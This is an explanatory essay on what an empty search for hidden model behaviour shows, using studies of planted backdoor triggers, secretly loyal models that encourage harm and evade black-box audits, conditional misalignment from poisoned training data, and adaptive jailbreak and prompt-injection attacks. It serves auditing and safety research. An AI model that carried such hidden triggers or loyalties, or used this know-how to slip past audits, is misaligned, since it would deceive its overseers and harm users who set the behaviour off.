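# Residual risk when a search for hidden model behaviour finds nothing

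## What a "nothing found" claim says

Developers search large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for hidden faults before release and often afterwards. In a practice called red teaming, they hire people or run programs to try to make a model misbehave. Many of these searches find nothing, and the developer or an outside auditor then publishes that result along with the effort spent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, reports such a result with more than 3,000 hours of red teaming. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a search finds nothing. Its size depends on what the search could have found, and readers can learn little about that from the number of hours spent.

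A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Most dispositions show up within a few hours of ordinary use. Some stay hidden until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, brings them out.

The developers of the public French-English models in *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words during training so that researchers could test searches on it. The model with 8 billion parameters normally continues English text in English, but when the text contained the three words, it switched to French in 98.9% of cases over a test set of 1,000 documents. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) later examined the inside of this model. The model reads the three words as nine tokens, or text fragments. When the researchers shuffled these tokens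 at random, the internal signal that leads to French failed to form. Reordering whole words disrupted the trigger much less, and four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time. A tester who happened on the right fragments in the wrong order would presumably have seen ordinary English and moved on.

Suppose an operator had told the same model to write only in English. A user who talks it into writing French has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. That user already knew the goal was French, whereas a tester looking for the trigger doesn't know its wording and may not know to watch for a change of language.

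Triggers need not be phrases. *ContextBench* (2025) includes models that react to a system log showing that an audit is under way, and others that react to any mention of events after a certain date. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to slant its answer only when a user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. They point out that training can leave a model with such a conditional behaviour whether or not anyone intended it.

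### Why the claims count effort

The person who has to decide about a release would rather know how often the model will fail. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the definition from traditional software engineering. In the simplest case the probability of failure on the next input is

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. Engineers call P the operational profile. Without P there is no p. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who brings nine tasks like the easier test for each task like the harder one would see it fail about 13% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the same model fails about 41% of the time.

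A developer with access to real traffic can estimate P, up to a point. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a newer model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, measured the rates of twenty kinds of misbehaviour, and compared them with the rates in real traffic after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, which they think was mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. They also warn that new applications, new tools and world events change what people type, so each forecast holds only for traffic like the sample. The method can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in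 a simulation of 1 million.

The formula works even less well for a hidden trigger. Ordinary users will almost never use the three Latin words, but a person who knows them and wants the effect almost certainly will.

Search effort, the hours, queries, computation or money a search used, avoids these difficulties because it is in the past and can be recorded. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported using over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for one class of jailbreak. Because that figure involves no assumptions about future users, it can't be used on its own to predict what they will encounter.

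### Three propositions that readers confuse

An invented audit will serve as the example from here on. A team searches a language model for hidden triggers for 40 hours, and its whole report reads "40 hours, nothing found". A reader might take this to mean any of the following:

- The model has no trigger.
- Finding a trigger in the model costs more than 40 hours of work.
- Nobody will meet a trigger while using the model.

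A model can have a trigger that testers are unlikely to find, whether or not users are likely to set it off. Someone who doesn't know the three-word trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model could probably type for years without hitting on it, and so could the model's ordinary users. With the date-sensitive models, a team working before the date could search for months and find nothing if it didn't think to invent future news. Once the date has passed, however, any user who mentions the news sets the behaviour off.

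The 40 hours support the claim that "the model has no trigger" only if the team would probably have found a trigger had there been one. The chance of finding it is the detection probability, which a team can estimate by searching for planted triggers. It can be very small. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) worked mostly with a small model whose vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and one of the planted phrases was four tokens long. There are about 5.8 × 10^18 phrases of that length, so a program that sent two million of them at random would have about one chance in three trillion of including the right one. A sensible team wouldn't guess at random, so its detection probability depends on the search method it used.

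Khilar reviews cryptographic proofs that, for certain classes of neural network, someone who constructs the weights can hide a trigger so well that no efficient auditor can detect it, even with access to every parameter. Where these proofs apply, a search of any feasible length would find nothing even if a trigger were present. The proofs do not obviously extend to triggers installed by ordinary training, and Khilar cites an argument that auditors can in principle reconstruct those triggers.

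The claim about how much effort it takes to find the trigger needs different support, because it rests on one failed search by one team. Another team with a better method might succeed in an hour, and the same team might have succeeded with more luck. So the reader has to assume that the team searched at least as well as the people who might look for the trigger later, and that its failure wasn't just bad luck. Even then, the figure applies only to people who have to search, and not to whoever planted the trigger, since they already know it.

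A search can support a claim about what users will meet only if its inputs have a known relation to the inputs of future use, and in red teaming they usually don't. Zhao separates testing that hunts for faults, which deliberately favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing that imitates use to estimate a failure rate. Red teaming is the first kind. Scale makes the gap worse. With more than a billion users running AI agents continuously, a failure probability of one in a billion can still produce many failures, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes. The same input can also get different answers, because a language model draws them partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that harmful outputs can be rare among a model's possible answers and still occur once deployment is large enough. The smallest Gaperon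 model switched to French in 91.2% of its tests, so a tester who typed the right three words once would have missed the effect about one time in eleven.

None of this makes an empty search worthless. If the team would have found a certain sort of trigger nine times in ten, its failure is good evidence that the model has no trigger of that sort. If it could never have found one, the failure is no evidence at all. With no premise added, the 40 hours can support only an effort-relative claim: a specified searcher, using a specified method and budget, found nothing. (The searcher is whoever or whatever looks for the trigger, whether a person, a program or an AI agent.)

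### Jailbreaks and hidden triggers

Most published figures on effort come from searches for jailbreaks, which differ from the search in the invented audit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a typical set-up. Participants receive eight harmful requests and try to develop a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In this set-up, it has to draw detailed answers to all eight. Participants know the behaviour they want and only need to find an input that produces it. They can also read each reply and judge whether their last change brought them closer.

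An auditor looking for a hidden trigger may know neither the input that activates it nor the behaviour that results. Haselhorst and colleagues describe an auditor who receives a finished model, has no information about either, and must certify it anyway. They find that most existing detectors assume a particular behaviour in advance, and many need labelled examples of it. Their own method doesn't make that assumption. However, their test prompts included a few groups chosen for their closeness to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain some like them. That may well be true, but it shows how hard it is for researchers who made a trigger to imitate an auditor's ignorance of it. One remedy is blind auditing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a protocol in which one team trains models with hidden objectives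 and another team tries to detect them. In that study, models with a narrow hidden loyalty got past black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs.

The data lean towards jailbreaks because a sponsor can define in advance what counts as one, offer a prize and time the winners. A search for an unknown trigger in a model that may not have one has no natural end, so time to discovery can be measured only in experiments with planted triggers. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour, such as a switch of language, but doesn't know the trigger is in an intermediate position. Jailbreak figures probably carry over best to this auditor, but even here they need a large discount, because many different inputs will usually work for a jailbreak and only a handful of word orders work for the Gaperon trigger.

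### The fields of a complete claim

An effort-relative claim needs nine fields. The table lists them alongside two invented searches. The audit team could honestly have summed up either search as "40 hours, nothing found".

| Field | What it records | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact model and everything around it | Public chat product, filters on | Bare model, no filters |
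| Behaviour sought | What would have counted as a find | "Anything odd" | A switch of language |
| Searcher | Who or what searched | Two employees new to the work | Four outside specialists with a program |
| Access | What the searcher could see and change | Chat window | Weights, plus an earlier clean version |
| Method | How the searcher chose inputs | Prompts written by hand | Program that generates and varies prompts |
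| Budget | What the search consumed | 20 hours each, 900 prompts | 10 hours each, 2 million prompts |
| Judge of success | Who or what decided that a reply was a find | The searchers' impression | Language detector, checked on known cases |
| Stopping rule | Why the search ended | The team ran out of ideas | The team fixed 40 hours in advance |
| Outcome | What happened to every attempt | Nothing seen, 200 prompts timed out | Nothing seen, all runs completed |

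Search B sent more than 2,000 times as many prompts in the same 40 hours. But it could have missed any behaviour other than a change of language, and it tested a model without the filters that users will have.

The system version covers more than the model's name. Zhao's list includes the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and request routing, and changing any of these can invalidate earlier evidence. Describing the behaviour and the method precisely shows readers the limits of the claim. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) specifies two Anthropic models, four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories. Readers can therefore tell that the study does not cover human attackers or hidden triggers.

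The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can count failures as successes or miss real successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful jailbreaks, but a reading of the replies showed that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. When a search finds nothing, the concern is instead that the judge missed a real success. The same paper puts the sensitivity of the simple pattern-matching judges that come with most such programs at about 0.9, so they would miss about one success in ten. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets its threshold for success at half the score that a model without safeguards would get, so a reply just below it counts as a failed attack. There is no such threshold for an unknown behaviour. Anyone would notice French in the middle of an English text, but slightly worse advice to the customers of one company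 would probably pass as an ordinary mistake.

Stopping rules get less attention than they should. A team that stops at 40 hours because it has run out of ideas has learned less about the model than about the limits of its own ideas. If five teams searched and the developer published only the report from the one that found nothing, that report could mislead even if every other field in it were accurate.

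Finally, the outcome has to separate attempts that failed from attempts that never took place. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that timeouts and delivery failures do not show that a system resisted an attack. In search A, 200 of the 900 prompts timed out, so only 700 tested anything. The team could still have written "40 hours, nothing found" if 800 had timed out.

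## Specifying the searcher and the method

A description such as "four outside specialists with a program" omits most of what determines whether they could have found a trigger. A reader also needs to know what they knew about the model, how skilled they were, what they stood to gain, and whether they changed their approach when a prompt failed. How much each matters depends on who or what would set off the trigger after release.

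### Who or what sets off the trigger

A malicious searcher wants to use the hidden behaviour and must spend time, computation or money to find it. An attack cost is the right kind of claim for this searcher, because a trigger that costs more to find than it is worth will probably stay hidden. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about jailbreaks in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that real attackers have limited budgets and choose their methods by the return, so a developer who can't make attacks impossible can still make them too expensive. The claim is reliable only to the extent that the audit team resembles the attacker.

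Ordinary users can trigger hidden behaviour without searching for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no malicious answers to a standard set of questions that researchers use to elicit them, but it sometimes gave them when the same questions mentioned fish or the sea. A user who was bored on a fishing trip got a malicious answer 8.7% of the time, and a user who was bored on a road trip never did. If one conversation in 1,000 were about a fishing trip (an invented figure), that rate would produce about 87 bad conversations per million, however hard the behaviour would be for an attacker to find. To support a claim about ordinary traffic, a search must therefore use inputs that resemble those of users, and enough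 of them to include rare topics such as fishing trips.

A trigger can also be a situation that nobody is looking for and that has not yet arisen. The date-sensitive models in ContextBench are one example, and an AI agent that behaved differently once it controlled real money would be another. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that testing can miss such cases because the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, and several hidden policies can produce the same outputs on every test input while differing elsewhere. Running the same tests for longer won't distinguish them. A search that finds nothing is evidence against such a trigger only if it put the model into the situation, or into an imitation that the model treats in the same way. A cost figure is irrelevant here because nobody will be paying to bring the situation about.

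### A precedent in product certification

An estimate of what an attack requires means little without a description of the attacker. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, an evaluator certifies that a product resists attackers up to a stated "attack potential". FMV, a Swedish agency that certifies products under the standard, lists the grades as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. At the evaluation level AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator shows that the product resists Basic attackers, reports any remaining weakness that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use, and doesn't consider attacks that require more than Enhanced-Basic potential.

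EURO MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, a supplement to the standard's evaluation method, lists five criteria for grading an attack: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, show the points used in the general scheme. Expertise earns from 0 points for a layman to 8 for multiple experts, and knowledge of the target earns from 0 for public information to 11 for critical information, so inside knowledge can count for more than a team of experts. These points should not carry over to language models unchanged, but the criteria transfer fairly well. A search for triggers needs two more criteria: what the searcher gains from finding one and whether the method adapts.

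### Access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. The searcher may see only the text that a model returns, or also the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, or everything, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the internal signals. For a commercial model, the lowest level is worth splitting in two, because someone at a chat window types prompts by hand and usually faces the product's filters, while a programming interface lets a program send millions of prompts.

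If the report doesn't state what access the searcher had, readers can't tell which attackers the result covers. A failed search through a chat window is poor evidence about what someone with the weights could find, and anyone can get the weights once a developer publishes them. A failed search with the weights is also weaker evidence than it seems about what people with only a chat window could find. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of jailbreak attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and measured the share of harmful requests on which each attack worked within ten steps. The two methods that needed only the model's text reached 98% and 86%. The method that used the weights reached 36%, so an auditor who relied on it would have run the weakest of the three searches despite having the most access.

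The same experiment included a version of the model with extra safety training. The weights-based method did better against that version than against the other, at 67%, while the other two methods did worse, at 75% and 83%. So a tester's choice of method could decide which of the two versions looked safer.

Attackers who lack access to a model's weights can also prepare attacks on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on one open model without using the weights of a second. When they tried the attacks on the second model, 15% of the requests succeeded. A claim about people without the weights is therefore weaker if they have a similar model to practise on.

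To isolate the effect of access, researchers have to keep the searcher the same. *AuditBench* (2026) does this by using an AI agent to look for hidden behaviours and adding one tool at a time. Some tools work through conversation alone, and others read or alter the model's internal signals. But an agent may leave a tool unused. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looking for hidden biases used the internal tools in 25% to 61% of its runs, depending on the tool. The access field should therefore record what the searchers used as well as what they were allowed to use.

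### Knowledge

The clearest evidence on how the searcher's knowledge affects an audit comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Lamerton and Roger studied three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that secretly favour one politician. The models encourage a user to do harm if the user holds extreme views and wants to act on them to the politician's advantage. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants. In 200 held-out conversations per model that met this condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time.

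The audit had five levels of knowledge. At each level, the researchers applied five fixed techniques, one of which was to ask the model about its loyalty. For each technique, they wrote ten prompts by hand and drew three answers to each, which gave 30 completions per technique for each model and level. They also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with the model, 20 times per model and level.

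| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections by fixed techniques, per cell | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the triggering condition | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the favoured person | 0–17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
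| 5 | Both the condition and the person | 0–33% | Behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

The fixed techniques produced no detections in 1,350 answers from the three models over the first three levels, even though the auditor knew the condition at the third. Knowing the person helped more, but the best result at level 4 was five detections in 30 answers. Part of that improvement may come from the scoring, because an answer counted as a detection only if it gave the right person, condition and behaviour, and a prompt that names the person already supplies one of the three.

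The results at level 5 need care because Petri also raised false alarms there. The smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for its loyal counterpart. At that level the agent played an angry supporter of the politician, and a small model may go along with such a user whether or not it is loyal. The fixed techniques raised no false alarms on untrained models, but only after the researchers read every answer flagged by an automatic judge. Of the 106 flagged answers across all the models they audited, 71 were genuine. An auditor who suspects a particular loyalty therefore needs a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger tried the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with different names, the true name brought out the loyalty in 18% of answers, and four other politicians' names did so in 4% to 8%.

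An auditor at a low level could in principle try every pairing of person and condition. With 200 people and 50 conditions (again invented numbers) and 20 audits per pair, that means 200,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger call this computationally prohibitive even for moderately broad lists. They suggest starting with the people an attacker would plausibly want to favour.

Their samples are small, and 30 completions from ten prompts are fewer than 30 independent attempts. They tested only one kind of loyalty and did not test methods that look inside the model, which they think might do better. Even so, their result is a problem for reports that say only "no secret loyalty found". At the first three levels of knowledge, that statement would have been true of all three models, even though each had a loyalty that a suitable user would have met in most conversations. Stating the searcher's level of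 knowledge helps readers judge how surprising an empty result is. The result also covers only attackers who know no more than the searcher did, and an attacker may have learned the favoured person's name from an insider. Security researchers usually assume, as Nasr and colleagues do, that the attacker knows how the system works.

Knowing how a model was trained can also shorten a search a great deal. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the triggers resembled the training data or the instructions that went with it. An auditor who knew about the fish recipes would probably have asked about the sea in the first hour. Access to the training data helps even more. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate samples of training conversations by how concerning they were. In the three mixtures where they diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones, the top-rated conversations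 included at least one planted one. They warn that an attacker might disguise the data better. If a report omits what the team knew about the training, readers can't tell whether the team had a lead.

### Skill and incentives

Nasr and colleagues note that human red teamers vary in skill. The gap can be large even with the same tools. In the tests for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on the two models where any were found. If a report omits the searchers' skill level, "nothing found" could mean that experts failed or that beginners did. A job title isn't enough, because a person who has broken chat filters for years may never have looked for a hidden trigger.

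Skill has also become easier to buy. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI coding agents, using subscriptions of $20 to $200 and five data-centre GPUs per run, developed attack algorithms that beat the best previous ones. An attacker with little training could presumably use the same kind of agents. If the searchers in an audit worked without them, the report should say so, because two employees new to the work and without agents no longer represent what two beginners can do.

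Incentives are harder to record, and Common Criteria's list of five factors doesn't include them. A specialist on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not they find anything. An employee who finds a trigger may hold up a release that colleagues have worked on for months. An attacker who expects to profit has reason to keep going after several days without progress. If the report doesn't mention incentives, readers will tend to assume that the searchers tried as hard as an attacker would, which can't be confirmed from the number of hours they worked.

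AI agents can stop early too. In *How to train your model organism*, the agent's instructions encouraged it to use most or all of its 15 turns. With conversation alone it used 3.4 on average, and no run used all 15, so describing the search as having a budget of 15 turns would be accurate but misleading. The agent also worked longest on the bias it was worst at identifying, so more turns did not mean better results.

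### Fixed tests and adaptive methods

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations, many of which replayed a fixed set of prompts that had once worked on other models, had found near-zero attack success for most of these defences. Passing such a test shows only that a model resists those prompts, which its developer may well have prepared it for. An attacker who sees a prompt fail will write another. So "10,000 attacks, none successful" is weaker evidence if all 10,000 were chosen before the test began, and the method field has to include whether they were.

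*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results for one model can vary with the attacks used. The paper, from OpenAI, studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition all failed when replayed against GPT-5.6, a newer model. GPT-Red, an AI agent that OpenAI trained as a red teamer, succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same kind of scenario. On collections of strong attacks that the developers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted in between just over 50% and 89% of cases. Some of the remaining failures are probably scoring errors, but the competition result alone would have given a reader no reason to expect the results on the held-out attacks.

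An adaptive searcher needs feedback. GPT-Red could query the target model, often saw its full response and the token probabilities, and received scores from automatic judges. A hidden trigger, unlike a jailbreak, may give no sign that the searcher is getting closer. If a trigger requires three secret words and two of them have no visible effect, a program that learns from replies gets no useful feedback until it tries all three together. Token probabilities or internal signals might show a partial effect that the text doesn't, so an auditor with access to them may be able to adapt the search even when an auditor who sees only the text has to guess.

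### AI agents as searchers

Agents with feedback and a known goal improve quickly as their budgets grow. In one simulated business system in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming agent succeeded in about 37% of cases on its first round, in over 85% within three rounds and in nearly all after ten. A tester who stopped after one round would have recorded about 63% of those cases as resisted. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found that the number of successful attacks rose steadily as its agent generated more samples, so the search's stopping point gives little idea of how many attacks remained. The pattern also appears outside red teaming. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising agents' computation caps changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

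How an agent uses its queries also matters. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that built on its earlier attempts. Both did better with more queries, but the second did better with the same number, especially when that number was large. They then had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, try to steal data from a coding agent in ten simulated scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Someone who used only GPT-5.5 might have concluded from its lack of progress that there were no more attacks to find.

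The same doubt applies when a team stops because it has run out of ideas. A second, stronger searcher can sometimes resolve it. Against the 2025 competition scenarios, GPT-5.5 without access to the target did about as well as the human red teamers, and GPT-Red did far better. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. A careful audit would probably use both human and automated red teamers.

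It also matters whether the searcher helped make the model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then used GPT-Red to test it. When such a searcher finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence than the same result from an independent searcher, because training may have removed mainly the faults that this searcher finds. OpenAI kept some scenarios and attacks out of training, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The searcher field should record whether the searcher's earlier finds were used to train the model.

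All these red-teaming agents knew their goal. The secret-loyalty audit, in which Petri found nothing at the first three levels, is a better guide when the behaviour behind a trigger is unknown.

### The searcher in the invented audit

The table fills in the searcher for the two invented searches. All of its details are invented too.

| Field | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the search stands in for | The team never decided | An outsider who obtains the weights and looks for the trigger |
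| Access granted | Chat window, filters on | Weights, plus an earlier clean version |
| Access used | The same | Text and token probabilities from both versions; no internal signals |
| Knowledge of the behaviour | None | The team suspects a switch of language |
| Knowledge of the training | None | The team knows which training stage separates the two versions, but hasn't seen the data |
| Skill | New to the work, no AI help | Experienced with jailbreaks, but not with hidden triggers |
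| Incentives | Salary; a find would delay their employer's release | Fixed fee, plus a bonus for a confirmed find |
| Adaptation | By hand, from impressions of the replies | The program chooses new prompts in the light of earlier results |
| Part in making the model | None | None |

The team behind search B can now report that four outside specialists with experience of jailbreaks spent 40 hours using an adaptive program to look for a trigger that would make the model switch language, and found none. The specialists had the weights and an earlier clean version of the model, but not the training data. This result is useful to a developer worried about theft of the weights, although thieves who have searched for triggers before might find one the specialists missed. It is of little use for ordinary traffic, because the program's 2 million prompts probably didn't resemble what users type.

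Search A supports a much smaller claim. Two beginners with no lead to follow and some reason to hope for an empty result tried 700 prompts in a chat window and noticed nothing odd. The developer might still learn something about mistakes that customers would notice at once. But the search is close to useless as a stand-in for a determined attacker, and another 40 hours from the same two people would change that very little.

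## Measuring search effort

Whether 40 hours is a lot of searching depends on what the searchers did and on how quickly more work raises the chance of finding hidden behaviour. Computer security researchers studied both questions in the early 1990s, and most of the problems they found also apply to language models.

### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a comparable measure for security and concluded that time was rarely the right variable. A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a break-in, however weak its defences are. They proposed to count the attackers' effort instead, including their money, hours, skill and any practice on other systems. If E is the effort it takes to achieve the next breach,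 then

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. An owner who wants the chance of a break-in next year also has to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues left that out on purpose, because it depends on the system's surroundings. Effort-relative claims leave it out too.

The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, gives the chance of success in the next small unit of effort for a searcher who has failed so far. If the hazard is a constant λ, then R(e) = exp(−λe), and a team that has failed for 40 hours can expect to need as much further effort as when it began. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that the hazard is constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should make it fall, but they also learn from their failures, which should make it rise. Password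 guessing is a simple example of a rising hazard. With n equally likely passwords and no repeats, the next guess after m failures has a 1/(n − m) chance of being right. Each failed guess is therefore useful, and the attacker could sell the list of failures.

If the hazard were constant and the same for everyone, 40 people working for one hour each would test a system as well as one person working for 40 hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption very naive, and for language models it surely is, since 40 beginners would probably spend their hour trying much the same ideas.

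R(e) also need not fall to zero as effort increases. A system might withstand unlimited effort, and even an unlimited search cannot find a trigger in a model that has none.

The hardest case for the theory was the Trojan horse, a program with a harmful function deliberately hidden in it. The effort goes into planting the function before the system is in use, and setting it off later takes almost no effort. Littlewood and colleagues set such faults aside and worked on attacks that exploit other weaknesses. A trigger planted in a language model is much closer to a Trojan horse than to the attacks they studied.

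### The intrusion experiments

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, tried to measure effort in practice. They invited computer engineering students to attack a university network of 22 workstations while other people were using it. Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches. The researchers hoped to combine time, expertise and other resources into a single number but did not find a way.

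Effort was hard to measure partly because the records were poor. Some students reported only their hours at the keyboard and left out planning, and those who worked on several attacks at once couldn't say how long each had taken. Even perfect records would not have been enough. In one attack, a password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on 22 machines and revealed seven passwords. That is about 528 machine-hours, but the student may have worked for only a small part of one day. The program was publicly available, so somebody else had done most of the labour. In another case, nine students all succeeded with the same well-known attack, but one took much longer than most of the others because he had to look up the details. His time depended as much on what he already knew as on the system.

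*An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) used data from a student experiment of this kind to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. They have little success in the first and last phases and much more in the middle. According to *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, the times between breaches in the middle phase followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard produces. In real-world data, however, *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) found that a log-normal distribution fitted the times between detected intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. It measured calendar time, so it doesn't show how success depends on effort, but it is a reason to check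 before assuming a constant hazard.

If the three phases carry over to language models, two 40-hour searches can end in different phases. The four specialists in search B had never looked for hidden triggers and worked for ten hours each, so they may have spent most of that time learning. If so, another ten hours each might be more productive than the first ten. The same extra time would probably add little for a team that had already tried every standard method. An hourly log of the searchers' work would let a reader tell these cases apart.

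### Units of effort

The table compares the two invented searches in five units. It assumes a model with 8 billion parameters and 500 tokens for each prompt and reply together. The two employees cost $60 an hour, the four specialists cost $200 an hour, and search B also uses about $100 of computing time. These figures are also invented. The table gives computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of floating-point operations, the basic calculations a model performs.

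| Unit | Search A | Search B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Completed prompts | 700 | 2 million | about 2,900 |
| Tokens | 350,000 | 1 billion | about 2,900 |
| Computation by the model | 5,600 TFLOPs | 16 million TFLOPs | about 2,900 |
| Cost | $2,400 | $8,100 | 3.4 |

Search B was the same size as search A, about three times as large, or thousands of times as large, depending on the unit used to measure it.

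Hours of expert work are a suitable measure of effort when a search's progress depends on people having ideas, and AISI reports some of its jailbreak results this way. But hours don't account for skill, tools or preparation. Testers who prepare for a month and then break a model in an hour can truthfully report one hour. A team that wants its search to look thorough can inflate its total by counting meetings or a night when a program ran unattended.

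Providers can easily count and limit queries, but the work behind each query varies widely. In the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, one step of the attack that uses the model's weights counts as one query, although it runs the model on 128 candidate prompts before choosing one. A searcher can also keep the count low by practising on another model first. An auditor can raise it by sending near-copies of the same prompt, so a reader who sees only "2 million prompts" can't tell how many were different.

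Counting tokens accounts for the length of prompts and replies, and providers usually charge by the token. The total depends heavily on what the team includes. In the same experiments, the target's replies averaged between 180 and 320 tokens, while the model that judged each reply read about 2,000, so leaving out the judge would exclude most of the text. A token also takes far more computation in a large model than in a small one, and a team can easily inflate the count by padding every prompt.

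Floating-point operations correct for the size of the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the cost of running a model once over a text as

C ≈ 2NL,

where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. They chose this unit because it doesn't depend on the hardware and because it puts very different attacks on one scale. (Cryptographers would state such a count in bits.) It gives no weight to human thought, however, and they acknowledge that it ignores practical limits such as memory and delay. It also rewards waste, since a clumsy program scores higher than an efficient one that covers the same ground. A larger target raises the score as well. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, the computation that the weights-based attack needed for 50% success rose 20-fold. As the largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest, most of the rise simply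 reflects the higher price of each step.

Measures in money, such as the dollar metric of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, are attractive because only money can combine a specialist's fee with a computing bill and be compared directly with what an attacker hopes to gain. However, prices change and differ between buyers. An attacker with a stolen account pays nothing for computation, and an auditor can double the cost of a search by hiring more expensive people. Labour can also cost far more than everything else. The longest runs by Ehghaghi and colleagues took about 10 GPU hours for 200 harmful requests. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, that is ten cents a request, which is less than a specialist would charge for reading the results. A dollar figure is therefore most useful when the report also gives the hours, computation and prices used to calculate it.

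### Risk against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues used their unit of effort to plot how jailbreak risk grows with an attacker's effort. Each trial starts with one harmful request. At every step, the attack proposes a prompt, the target replies and a judge model decides whether the attack has worked. The trial ends at the first success or after ten queries.

The compute for a step includes that of every model run in it. The template-based attack runs only the target and the judge, while the refinement attack also runs a second language model to write its prompts. The gradient-based attack, which uses the weights, runs the target more than a hundred times per step and requires by far the most compute.

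For each limit on the number of queries, the researchers plot the share of trials that have succeeded against the average computation per trial. A trial adds no more computation once it succeeds. They define C@0.5, the computation needed for 50% success, as the smallest average at which at least half of the trials have succeeded. If fewer than half succeed within ten queries, they set C@0.5 to infinity.

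They tested ten open models from three families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. The next table shows results for four successive training stages of one model, Tulu3-8B, on the 200 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Each cell gives C@0.5 in TFLOPs, followed by the share of requests on which the attack had worked after ten queries.

| Training stage | Gradient-based | Refinement | Template-based |
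|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
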